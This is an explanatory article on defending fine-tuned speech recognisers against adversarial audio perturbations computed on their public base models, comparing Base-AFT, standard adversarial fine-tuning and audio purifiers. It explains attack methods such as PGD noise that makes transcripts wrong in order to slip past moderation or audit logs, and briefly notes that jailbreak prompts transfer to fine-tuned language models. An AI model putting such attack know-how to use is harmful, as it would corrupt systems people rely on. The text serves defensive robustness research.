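# Fine-tuning defences against adversarial examples crafted on the base model

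## Why attacks on a public model also work on models fine-tuned from it

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network that someone else has trained and training it further on new data for a new purpose. Many organisations get their speech recognisers and image classifiers this way because they lack the data and computing power to train one from scratch. The starting network, called the *base model*, is often one whose weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anybody can download. Organisations tend to keep the resulting *fine-tuned model* private.

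Keeping a fine-tuned model private gives it limited protection, because an attacker can study the public base model instead. Small changes to an input that make the base model fail very often make the fine-tuned model fail too. Most defences against this act during fine-tuning. Some train the new model on inputs altered to fool the base model, some penalise large shifts in its internal activations when the input changes slightly, and some push it to differ from the base model. When these defences have a drawback, it is usually more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

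### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

Suppose a Portuguese company fine-tunes Whisper, OpenAI's public speech recogniser, on thirty hours of local recordings. A customer says "O comboio chegou à estação com dez minutos de atraso" (the train arrived at the station ten minutes late), and the model transcribes it correctly. Then someone adds a faint hiss to the same recording, and the transcript becomes "Legendas pela comunidade Amara.org. Obrigado por assistir" (subtitles by the Amara.org community, thank you for watching). The company is hypothetical, but *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) prints these transcripts as an example of what Whisper produces under attack. When the network can extract little from the audio, it outputs text that was common in its training data. That text is fluent, so the transcript shows no sign of the error.

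The hiss is an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it is usually a cap ε on how much any single pixel may change, so "ε = 8" lets each pixel change by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. This is an ℓ∞ bound; an ℓ2 bound instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

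For sound, the budget is more naturally expressed as a *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of speech power divided by noise power, in decibels. Nafez and colleagues use a budget of 27 dB, at which the noise has about 1/500 of the speech's power. They enforce it by capping the noise in each audio sample at about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude, so louder recordings get a larger allowance. Their perturbed Polish recordings score 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, though a listener may still notice a hiss in the pauses between words.

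To find a good perturbation within the budget, the attacker uses the same machinery that trains networks. A *loss* ℓ(x; y) measures how far the model's output for input x is from the right answer y. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input, with the help of the gradient ∇ₓℓ, which gives, for every number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number grows. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which in this use really climbs, repeats one update:

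$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t; y))\big)$$

Each round computes the gradient at the current version of the recording and moves every audio sample up or down by a small step α, using only the gradient's sign for that sample. The projection Π then pulls any sample that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range B. After K rounds, the perturbation is δ = x_K − x. A single step of size ε gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

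Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for trusting PGD as a yardstick. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work some other way.

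### What the later numbers measure

The *latent representation* h(x) is the vector of activations the model computes for input x at a chosen layer. The *Jacobian* J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of those activations (or of the final outputs) with respect to the input, with one row per activation and one column per input number. For a small perturbation δ, h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x)δ. If multiplying by J(x) makes a particular δ much larger, a barely audible hiss in the input causes a large change in the activations.

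*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unmodified inputs, and *robust accuracy* is accuracy on adversarially perturbed ones. Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack and perturbation budget, and a stronger attack can only lower it. The *attack success rate* is not always the complement of robust accuracy, because papers compute it differently. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2022 study of public image models, Ban and Dong count every error on the perturbed test set, including images the model would have got wrong anyway. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), Zhang, Song and colleagues attack only images that the model classifies correctly when unmodified, so the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

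Speech recognition uses the *word error rate* (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S, D and I are the numbers of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the reference into the transcript, and N is the number of words in the reference. In the train example, the reference has ten words and the attacked transcript has seven, with none in common. That makes seven substitutions and three deletions, so the WER is 100%. The WER can exceed 100% because Whisper sometimes repeats itself in a loop under attack, and every extra word counts as an insertion. The character error rate is the same measure computed over letters instead of words.

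### What the attacker has

In most of this literature, the attacker has downloaded the base model and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it. The attacker can therefore run a *white-box attack* on the base model, meaning an attack computed with full access to a model's parameters. The attacker has no such access to the fine-tuned model and never queries it while preparing the perturbation. The attacker then uses a perturbation that makes the base model err (a *base-effective perturbation*) unchanged against the fine-tuned model. *Adversarial transfer* occurs when the perturbation makes that model err too.

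Nafez and colleagues further limit their study to an attacker who wants any wrong transcript, not a particular one. A wrong transcript is enough to escape content moderation, keyword search or audit logs. The attacker also edits the audio file directly, so the perturbation does not have to survive being played through a loudspeaker in a room.

Attackers who know more than this exist, and a defence may stop the ignorant ones without stopping them. One can rank the attacker's knowledge in four steps:

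1. The base model only.
2. The base model and the defence. This is an *adaptive attacker*, who can repeat the organisation's training recipe on other data and attack the resulting *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the private one.
3. The base model, the defence and the private training data. The surrogate now differs from the target only through the randomness of training.
4. Full white-box access to the fine-tuned model.

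This ranking does not cover an attacker who can query the private model and see its answers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns that keeping the model and the data secret is not enough against someone who can probe the target.

The threat extends beyond speech. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes the same zero-query attack for public encoders of EEG recordings (electrical activity of the brain), and notes that many separate private systems may rely on one such encoder, making its weaknesses a shared risk. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, December 2025) reports that jailbreak prompts optimised on a public language model transfer best to models fine-tuned from that model.

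### Why the perturbation carries over

When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the other. Further training removes little of this shared vulnerability, and that needs an explanation.

Let g_b be the gradient of the base model's loss with respect to the input, and g_t the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss at the same input. For a small perturbation the fine-tuned model's loss changes by roughly g_t · δ. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best the attacker can do on the base model, to first order, is to push straight along its gradient, δ = ε g_b / ‖g_b‖. Putting this into the fine-tuned model's loss gives

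$$\Delta \ell_t \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \frac{g_b \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_b \rVert} \;=\; \varepsilon\, \lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this expression for surrogate models in general. An attacker with white-box access to the target would achieve ε‖g_t‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. The ℓ∞ case works much the same way, except that what counts is whether the two gradients agree in sign. If they agree on the input numbers that carry 80% of g_t's total magnitude and disagree on the rest, the transferred attack keeps 80 − 20 = 60% of the white-box effect.

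A fine-tuned model's gradients start out equal to its base model's and drift away only as far as training moves the weights. For unrelated models, one would expect a cosine near zero, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. Ban and Dong measured how far the weights moved in each layer of three public image models and found that the layers nearest the input move least. They then built an attack that disturbs only those early layers. A single perturbation, reused for every image, produced average error rates between 72% and 95% on ten downstream tasks, depending on the base model. Their measurement is relative, because they scaled each model's changes to run from 0 to 1. They warn that the parameters can change a lot overall, so the claim that fine-tuning moves the weights little is safest for the early layers.

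Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on surrogates trained separately from the target, so applying it to fine-tuned models requires a small inference. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They attacked a classifier of postal digits with FGSM perturbations computed on another network, which was trained on a different collection of handwritten digits, and varied only how the two networks were related. The target's accuracy under attack was above 80% when both networks had started from random weights, 70.59% when both descended from a third network, and 17.53% when the target was fine-tuned directly from the network used to compute the perturbations.

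On that last pairing, the transferred perturbations did more damage than FGSM run on the target itself. An optimal white-box attack would do at least as much damage as the transferred perturbations, since it could always use them, so the result mostly reflects how weak a one-step attack like FGSM is.

The first-order formula also has limits, because PGD takes many steps. Mądry and colleagues observed that as perturbations grow, they align less with the gradient at the starting point, and some even point against it. The formula explains why transfer happens and what it depends on, but we shouldn't expect it to predict a word error rate.

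A defence can make the fine-tuned model safer against perturbations that work on the base model by shrinking the fine-tuned model's gradient or turning it away from the base model's. Shrinking the gradient is better, because a model with a large gradient in a new direction resists the base model's perturbations but remains vulnerable to anyone who finds that direction. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* similarly notes that a low transfer rate may only reflect a badly matched source model and does not necessarily mean that the target is robust.

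### How large the problem is in speech recognition

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public speech recognisers (two sizes of Whisper, wav2vec2-large and MMS-1B) on about thirty hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, producing twelve models. They then attacked each model with perturbations computed on its base model, using fifty steps of a refined PGD. The average WER of the fine-tuned models rose from 16.4 on clean recordings to 92.6 under attack, and the character error rate rose from 4.3 to 48.3. WER under attack ranged from 68.4 for the larger Whisper in Polish to 110.0 for the smaller Whisper in Arabic.

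The base models average about 136 under the same perturbations, so fine-tuning weakens the attack somewhat, but not enough to make the transcripts much more useful.

Ordinary noise does much less damage than the attack. When the researchers added a babble of background voices at 15 dB, with about sixteen times the power of the adversarial noise, the WER of three fine-tuned Polish models rose by 3.3 to 10.4 points. The attack raised the WER of the same three models from around 10 to around 85. The direction of the perturbation evidently matters far more than its loudness.

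To test whether 30 hours of fine-tuning was too little, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the recognisers on 1,000 hours of recorded Polish parliamentary debates, and attacked them after 30 hours and then after every further 100. Clean WER fell steadily, but attacked WER fell by only 4 to 5 points over the whole run and ended near 82%. They conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and not caused by too little data.

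That may be slightly too strong. The experiments covered only one language and made a single pass through the data, which is a gentle form of training even when it is long. But organisations train this way, so in practice, more of their own data will not stop these attacks.

### Adversarial training and why it usually costs accuracy

The standard remedy for adversarial perturbations of any origin is to put the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

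$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights (no longer an angle), L for the loss, and 𝔼 for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. Each training step first runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. Because this changes the model, the next step has to compute new perturbations. *Standard adversarial fine-tuning* is this procedure started from a base model instead of random weights.

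Adversarial training partly protects a network against attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network has 45.8% robust accuracy at ε = 8. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports 3.5% robust accuracy for the normally trained network.

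Those numbers are old, but robust models still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture, so that differences in design don't hide the loss, and finds that it is substantial. One of the stronger robust models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reaches 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, and that is only at ε = 4. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as hard to handle.

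Researchers disagree about why making a model robust to adversarial examples lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. One view is that the loss is inherent. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that it is unavoidable in a simple setting, and they argue that robust and ordinary classifiers learn different features.

Suppose one strong clue to the label is right 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to alter. A thousand faint clues, taken together, are almost always right, but each is small enough for the attacker to reverse. An ordinary classifier will use the faint clues and be nearly perfect until someone attacks it. A robust classifier has to ignore them, so it is right only 95% of the time.

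The rival explanation is that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from limited data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* constructs a problem in which the best possible predictor is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy because it needs more examples to find that predictor. The problem is convex, so the optimiser getting stuck can't be the cause. If limited data also causes the trade-off in practice, more data should help, even if it is unlabelled. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, for linear regression, adding unlabelled data removes the trade-off entirely if an ordinarily trained model labels it. In the paper's experiments, the same method improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training on labelled data alone.

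Researchers have not settled on either view. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) shows that extra data can also widen the gap between robust and standard models. A third possible explanation is that the networks are too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks classified images accurately after normal training.

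The two main views are compatible, since one concerns the best classifier that could exist and the other concerns the classifier that training finds. The second looks more relevant for speech at 27 dB. The perturbed recordings remain intelligible, so a human listener is presumably an accurate and robust transcriber at that budget, which would mean that such a transcriber is possible.

A defender concerned only with attacks crafted on the base model may not need standard adversarial fine-tuning. To first order, that method penalises the size of the fine-tuned model's gradient in every direction, while an attacker who holds only the base model perturbs inputs in directions computed from that model. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step attack on its own weights, and 86.0% when the perturbations came from a normally trained copy. The two networks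 did not share weights as a base model and its descendant do, so the second figure overstates how well the defence would work in that setting. Still, the gap suggests that protection against transferred perturbations may be much easier to achieve than protection against all perturbations. Base adversarial fine-tuning (Base-AFT) relies on this assumption and trains the model on perturbations computed against the frozen base model.

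## Speech recognisers trained on their base model's perturbations

Base-AFT is one of three parts of TransferBreaker, the defence that Nafez and colleagues built for fine-tuned speech recognisers. The other two are a penalty on the model's latent representations and HybridGrad, a second kind of training perturbation meant for attackers who know the defence. Averaged over the study's twelve models, the full defence lowers WER under attack from 92.6 to 27.8, while standard adversarial fine-tuning lowers it to 42.8. The full defence also raises WER less on clean recordings, where the average is 16.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9 with TransferBreaker and 20.3 with standard adversarial fine-tuning.

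Base-AFT alone is enough for this level of protection against attacks crafted on the base model. Across the nine models for which the paper reports both versions, WER under attack averages 27.3 with Base-AFT alone and 28.4 with the full defence.

### Training and test conditions

The study covers two recogniser designs. Whisper (medium and large-v3-turbo) generates its transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Wav2vec2-large and MMS-1B instead output a probability distribution over symbols for each short frame of audio. Their training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), sums the probabilities of all possible alignments between those frames and the correct transcript.

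The 30 hours of training speech and 4 hours of test speech in each language come from Common Voice 24, Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. Every model was trained for four epochs, or passes through the training data.

During training, a ten-step version of PGD with momentum produces the perturbations. It starts from δ₀ = 0 and m₀ = 0 and repeats

$$m_{j+1} = \mu\, m_j + \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_{j+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{j+1}),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

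Here g_j is the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed recording, μ = 0.9 and α = ε/4. The running total m keeps most of the earlier gradients, so one unusual gradient can't easily reverse the direction of the attack. Base-AFT computes g_j on the frozen base model, whereas standard adversarial fine-tuning computes it on the model being trained.

The test attack takes fifty steps instead of the ten used in training, and it halves its step size whenever the loss has failed to improve for ten steps in a row. This makes it stronger, but it is limited to smaller perturbations. Its budget is 27 dB, compared with 22 dB in training, and a higher figure means a smaller perturbation. The change to each audio sample is capped at about 7.9% of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude in training and 4.5% in testing, a factor of 10^(5/20) ≈ 1.8. Nafez and colleagues reason that training perturbations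 don't need to be hard to hear, and that allowing larger ones makes up for using fewer attack steps.

The model trains on clean and perturbed recordings together. Its loss is the clean loss plus four times the loss on the perturbed version. The researchers chose four after trying 2, 4 and 6 with the full defence, and they used the same settings for standard adversarial fine-tuning.

### What each method penalises

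Write L_b and L_t for the losses of the base model and the fine-tuned model, and leave out the clean-loss term, which both methods share. Base-AFT first finds the perturbation that hurts the base model most, then trains the new model to cope with it:

$$\delta_{\text{base}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L_b(x+\delta, y), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_t(x+\delta_{\text{base}}, y)\big]$$

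Standard adversarial fine-tuning uses the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with L_t as the loss, so its perturbations change with the weights θ. In Base-AFT, each perturbation depends only on the recording and the frozen base model, so it stays the same throughout fine-tuning.

As before, g_b and g_t are the two models' input gradients, and a small perturbation δ changes L_t by roughly g_t · δ. Suppose the budget is a max-norm bound, as it is in these experiments. The best first-order attack on the base model moves every audio sample by the full ε in whichever direction raises the base model's loss, so δ_base ≈ ε sign(g_b). Substituting this into the fine-tuned model's loss gives

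$$L_t(x+\delta_{\text{base}}, y) \;\approx\; L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{b,i})$$

The best attack on the fine-tuned model itself uses the signs of g_t instead. Every product in the sum is then positive:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_t(x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}| \;=\; L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t \rVert_1$$

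For a general budget ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, the last term becomes ε‖g_t‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the q-norm is the *dual norm* of the p-norm. Standard adversarial fine-tuning therefore penalises the dual norm of the fine-tuned model's gradient, whereas Base-AFT penalises only the inner product of that gradient with the base model's worst direction.

Demontis and colleagues derived the same two quantities for the damage done by a white-box attack and by a transferred one. The quantities are equal when the two models are identical, as they are at the start of fine-tuning. Base-AFT and standard adversarial fine-tuning therefore begin with identical perturbations, which differ only once the weights change.

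Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved the dual-norm result for training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, where the penalty has weight ε/2. With Nafez and colleagues' weights of one and four, the same algebra gives 0.8ε, a heavier penalty for the same ε.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found experimentally that the first-order term accounts for most of the damage in image networks. Nafez and colleagues cite this result to justify using the approximation. They argue that first-order effects also dominate in speech at 27 dB, but they do not measure this.

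### A worked example

Take an input of just three numbers, with a max-norm budget of 0.1. Suppose the gradients at that input are

$$g_t = (3,\,-1,\,2), \qquad g_b = (1,\,2,\,-1)$$

The attacker, who has only the base model, uses the signs of g_b and adds (0.1, 0.1, −0.1). To first order, this changes the fine-tuned model's loss by 0.1 × (3 − 1 − 2) = 0. The Base-AFT term is zero, so training does not reduce it further unless it can go below zero.

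An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model uses the signs of g_t to choose the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.6, the standard term. So a model can satisfy Base-AFT completely and remain vulnerable to a white-box attack, because its gradient has turned away from the base model's worst direction without getting smaller.

If the last entry of g_t changes from 2 to 5, the Base-AFT term becomes 0.1 × (3 − 1 − 5) = −0.3, and the standard term rises to 0.9. The second model scores better than the first on the first-order Base-AFT objective, although a white-box attacker can do 50% more damage to it. The Base-AFT term is therefore not a true penalty on sensitivity, which would be zero when the gradient is zero and positive otherwise.

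The exact loss limits how much the base model's perturbations can help, because cross-entropy and CTC losses can't fall below zero. A perturbation can lower the loss by at most the loss on the clean recording. Once the model transcribes clean speech well, that loss is small, so there is little left to gain by making the perturbations helpful.

However, some of that gain could come from the models learning to exploit traces of the correct transcript in the noise. The attack uses the transcript to compute the noise, so it may leave such traces, and the models see thousands of these examples. The paper doesn't test for this. If the models do exploit the traces, they do so far from perfectly, since Base-AFT models still make more errors on attacked recordings than on clean ones.

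White-box tests on four of the Base-AFT models agree with the example. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations directly on Whisper-medium and wav2vec2 models for Polish and Portuguese, and WER reached 61.9 to 69.8, compared with 19.6 to 32.7 when the perturbations came from the base model. Standard adversarial fine-tuning had a white-box WER of 54.1 to 61.6, which is 7 to 9 points lower than Base-AFT.

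Base-AFT still helps somewhat against white-box attacks. Ordinary fine-tuned models reach 84 to 110 under transferred perturbations, and a good white-box attack would be at least as damaging. Training against one perturbation per recording evidently gives some protection against others, which one would not expect from the first-order analysis alone.

### In what sense Base-AFT is optimal

Nafez and colleagues call Base-AFT "optimal" for their setting, which is true almost by definition. The Base-AFT objective is the average loss that the assumed attacker causes, so minimising a different objective cannot make that loss lower. This doesn't guarantee that training will find the minimum, or that the model at the minimum will have a low WER on clean speech.

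Base-AFT also relies on the attacker crafting adversarial examples on the base model. It gives much less protection against an adaptive attacker, who attacks a surrogate instead.

An attacker who has only the base model can still choose a different algorithm. The researchers tried seven alternatives against the full defence, including PGD with 1,000 steps and several attacks designed to transfer well. Across three recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, none raised WER more than 3.6 points above its level under the paper's usual attack. These results suggest that the defence doesn't depend on the attacker using one particular method to increase the base model's loss, although the paper doesn't repeat the comparison for Base-AFT alone.

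All seven alternatives add noise to the waveform within the same 27 dB budget. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, used only the public Whisper-small model to craft their attack, but dropped that restriction. Their attack has four steps:

1. Convert the recording into the internal features of WavLM, a general-purpose speech model.
2. Change those features by up to 10% of their overall size so that Whisper-small makes mistakes.
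3. Turn the changed features back into audio with a vocoder, a network that synthesises speech.
4. Play the result to the target recogniser.

Four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small had a WER of 67% to 71% on this audio, compared with 75% for the undefended model and about 5.5% for human listeners. Liao and colleagues did not test Base-AFT, but it also trains on bounded waveform noise, so there is no obvious reason why it would do better.

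### Results by language and model

The comparison between the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning covers three of the four recognisers, omitting Whisper-large-v3-turbo. All figures below are WERs, and the last row is the unweighted average of the nine rows above it.

| Language | Model | Clean, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean, standard adversarial | Clean, Base-AFT | Attacked, ordinary fine-tuning | Attacked, standard adversarial | Attacked, Base-AFT |
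|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polish | Whisper-medium | 9.6 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 22.4 |
| Polish | wav2vec2-large | 12.2 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 86.2 | 33.7 | 24.0 |
| Polish | MMS-1B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 84.0 | 28.7 | 17.2 |
| Portuguese | Whisper-medium | 12.5 | 16.1 | 14.2 | 83.6 | 42.9 | 19.6 |
| Portuguese | wav2vec2-large | 19.8 | 26.4 | 23.2 | 109.9 | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| Portuguese | MMS-1B | 14.2 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 97.9 | 34.5 | 22.2 |
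| Arabic | Whisper-medium | 24.7 | 28.1 | 25.6 | 110.0 | 58.4 | 33.4 |
| Arabic | wav2vec2-large | 22.9 | 28.2 | 25.4 | 105.1 | 48.5 | 36.1 |
| Arabic | MMS-1B | 24.7 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 97.3 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Average | | 16.6 | 21.2 | 18.9 | 95.6 | 42.6 | 27.3 |

Base-AFT beats standard adversarial fine-tuning in every row, by 1.4 to 3.2 points on clean speech and 9.2 to 25.0 points on attacked speech.

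Before fine-tuning, the base models have an average WER of 25.2 on the same clean recordings, and ordinary fine-tuning lowers it to 16.6. Standard adversarial fine-tuning loses more than half of that improvement, while Base-AFT loses about a quarter. An organisation that fine-tunes a public model to get better transcripts would probably find Base-AFT's loss much easier to accept.

Most of the errors that Base-AFT models make under attack would occur without it. The attack adds about 8 errors per 100 words to their clean WER, compared with 21 for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 79 for ordinary fine-tuning. Arabic looks worst in the table because the Base-AFT models' clean WER there is already 26.4, which the attack raises to an average of 35.9.

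Under attack, the advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning averages 23 points for Whisper-medium, 12 for MMS-1B and 10 for wav2vec2-large. On clean recordings, it varies much less, from 2.1 to 2.5 points across the three.

None of these results has error bars. Nafez and colleagues say that repeating adversarial fine-tuning on four large recognisers would have required too many resources. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a gap of at least nine points in the same direction in all nine settings. But they could well explain the gap of about one point between Base-AFT alone and the full defence, and similar caution applies to other small differences in the study.

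### Very little data, and ordinary noise

To test the defence with much less than thirty hours of speech, the researchers fine-tuned Whisper-medium on about 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, which they expanded fourfold with altered copies of the recordings. They report results only for the full defence.

| Language | Condition | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full TransferBreaker |
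|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finnish | Clean | 19.8 | 15.8 | 17.6 |
| Finnish | Attacked | 132.9 | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| Vietnamese | Clean | 27.4 | 20.7 | 22.1 |
| Vietnamese | Attacked | 157.7 | 94.3 | 34.6 |

The defence works about as well here as it does with thirty hours of data, and the defended models are still more accurate on clean speech than the base model. This is encouraging for languages with few recordings, but without separate results for Base-AFT or standard adversarial fine-tuning, we can't tell how much each part contributes when data is this scarce.

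The full defence can also improve accuracy on poor recordings. When the Polish test recordings were compressed with a mobile-phone codec at 6.7 kilobits per second, the defended models had a lower WER than the ordinary ones on all three recognisers tested: 15.6 against 17.8 for Whisper-medium, 25.1 against 29.1 for wav2vec2 and 17.2 against 20.1 for MMS-1B. With a babble of voices in the background, the defended wav2vec2 and MMS-1B models again did better, but the defended Whisper-medium did slightly worse (13.2 against 12.9).

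The drop in accuracy on clean Common Voice recordings may therefore be larger than an organisation that transcribes phone calls would see. The paper tests only the full defence in these conditions, so the benefit may not come from Base-AFT.

### Why standard adversarial fine-tuning does worse

Nafez and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of speech recognition. A recogniser makes a long sequence of predictions, each chosen from more than 50,000 tokens in Whisper's case. Standard adversarial fine-tuning is meant to make all of these predictions insensitive to every small change in the audio. They argue that this constrains the model too much and makes it worse even against the perturbations the attacker will use.

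A simpler possibility is that standard adversarial fine-tuning needs more training, since its perturbations keep changing as the model trains. The researchers tested this in Polish by doubling its training from four epochs to eight. For Whisper-medium, WER under attack fell from 44.0 to 41.5, while Base-AFT reached 22.4 in four epochs. For wav2vec2, it fell from 33.7 to 31.4, compared with 24.0 for Base-AFT. Clean WER fell by 0.4 points for Whisper-medium and 0.3 for wav2vec2, but also stayed above Base-AFT's.

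Doubling the training is clearly not enough. Standard adversarial fine-tuning may not have reached its limit, since its results were still improving when the experiment ended. But even at the same rate of improvement, Whisper-medium would need about thirty more epochs to catch up, and progress usually slows down.

Two other patterns fit the researchers' explanation. Standard adversarial fine-tuning does worse on clean speech and against base-model attacks but better in the white-box test, as one would expect if it devoted some of the model's capacity to directions that a base-model attacker never uses. Its disadvantage against base-model attacks is also largest for Whisper, the only recogniser in the comparison that generates text token by token.

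The evidence from Whisper is weaker than it looks. Whisper tends to output repeated text under attack, so a modest difference in robustness can become a large difference in WER, even if standard adversarial fine-tuning constrains Whisper no more than the other recognisers.

The results also have explanations that don't involve sequences. Base-AFT models train on almost the same perturbations they face in the test, with differences mainly in the number of steps and the budget. Models usually do best on the kind of input they trained on, so this alone could give Base-AFT an advantage under attack.

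As the new model moves away from its base, perturbations from the frozen base model become less harmful to it and easier to withstand, whereas standard adversarial fine-tuning recomputes its perturbations to keep them as harmful as it can. This difference could also account for some of the advantage on clean speech.

The choice of settings may have put standard adversarial fine-tuning at a further disadvantage. The researchers chose the fourfold weight on perturbed recordings by testing the full defence, then used it for every method. The 22 dB training budget also means that standard adversarial fine-tuning penalises sensitivity to perturbations in all directions at 1.8 times the amplitude that the test allows. A smaller weight or a 27 dB budget might harm performance on clean speech less, and could make the model more or less robust to attack. Without those runs, some of the method's apparent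 weakness could be due to its settings.

Results in English make the general form of the explanation harder to accept. Liao and colleagues attacked a version of Whisper-small that had been adversarially trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, using perturbations computed on the original Whisper-small. Adversarial training lowered WER from 61.1 to 8.7 under PGD, and from 77.7 to 16.2 under a one-step-at-a-time momentum attack similar to the one Nafez and colleagues use in training. Clean WER rose only from 4.75 to 5.72. This suggests that adversarial training can protect a sequence model well against transferred perturbations with little loss of accuracy on clean speech.

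The two studies differ too much to settle the question. Whisper is already very accurate on English read speech, so it has less new material to learn there during adversarial training. Liao and colleagues also used a smaller model and capped the change to each audio sample at 0.02, however loud the recording was. One of their stronger transfer attacks still raised the adversarially trained model's WER to 30.3.

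Nafez and colleagues have good evidence that Base-AFT works better than standard adversarial fine-tuning against the attacker they assume, but much weaker evidence for why. A direct test would be to train models with both methods at several budgets and weights, and to repeat the comparison on a simple classification task with the same speech encoder. If the gap nearly disappeared on the simple task, the explanation based on long sequences would look much stronger.

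### Cleaning the audio instead

An organisation could also clean incoming audio before transcription instead of changing its model. Nafez and colleagues put two such cleaners in front of an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper-medium. The first, CleanUNet, is a general speech denoiser. The second, from *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024), adds a little random noise to drown out the perturbation, then reconstructs clean speech with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step.

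| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| CleanUNet denoiser | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| Base-AFT | 11.0 | 22.4 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Full TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

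The denoiser reduces clean accuracy by almost exactly as much as Base-AFT does, but leaves about three times as many errors under attack. General denoisers learn to remove the noise found in ordinary recordings, so it isn't surprising that they leave much of an adversarial perturbation in place.

The purifier defends better against the attack but more than doubles the errors on clean speech. This is a very poor trade-off because most recordings an organisation receives will be clean.

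Kühne and colleagues' original experiments show why their purifier works less well than expected here. They used it to protect Deep Speech, an older recogniser, against white-box attacks designed to force a particular transcript, such as "open all doors". These attacks succeeded on 71% to 94% of sentences, depending on length, without the purifier, and on none when the purifier used two steps of added noise.

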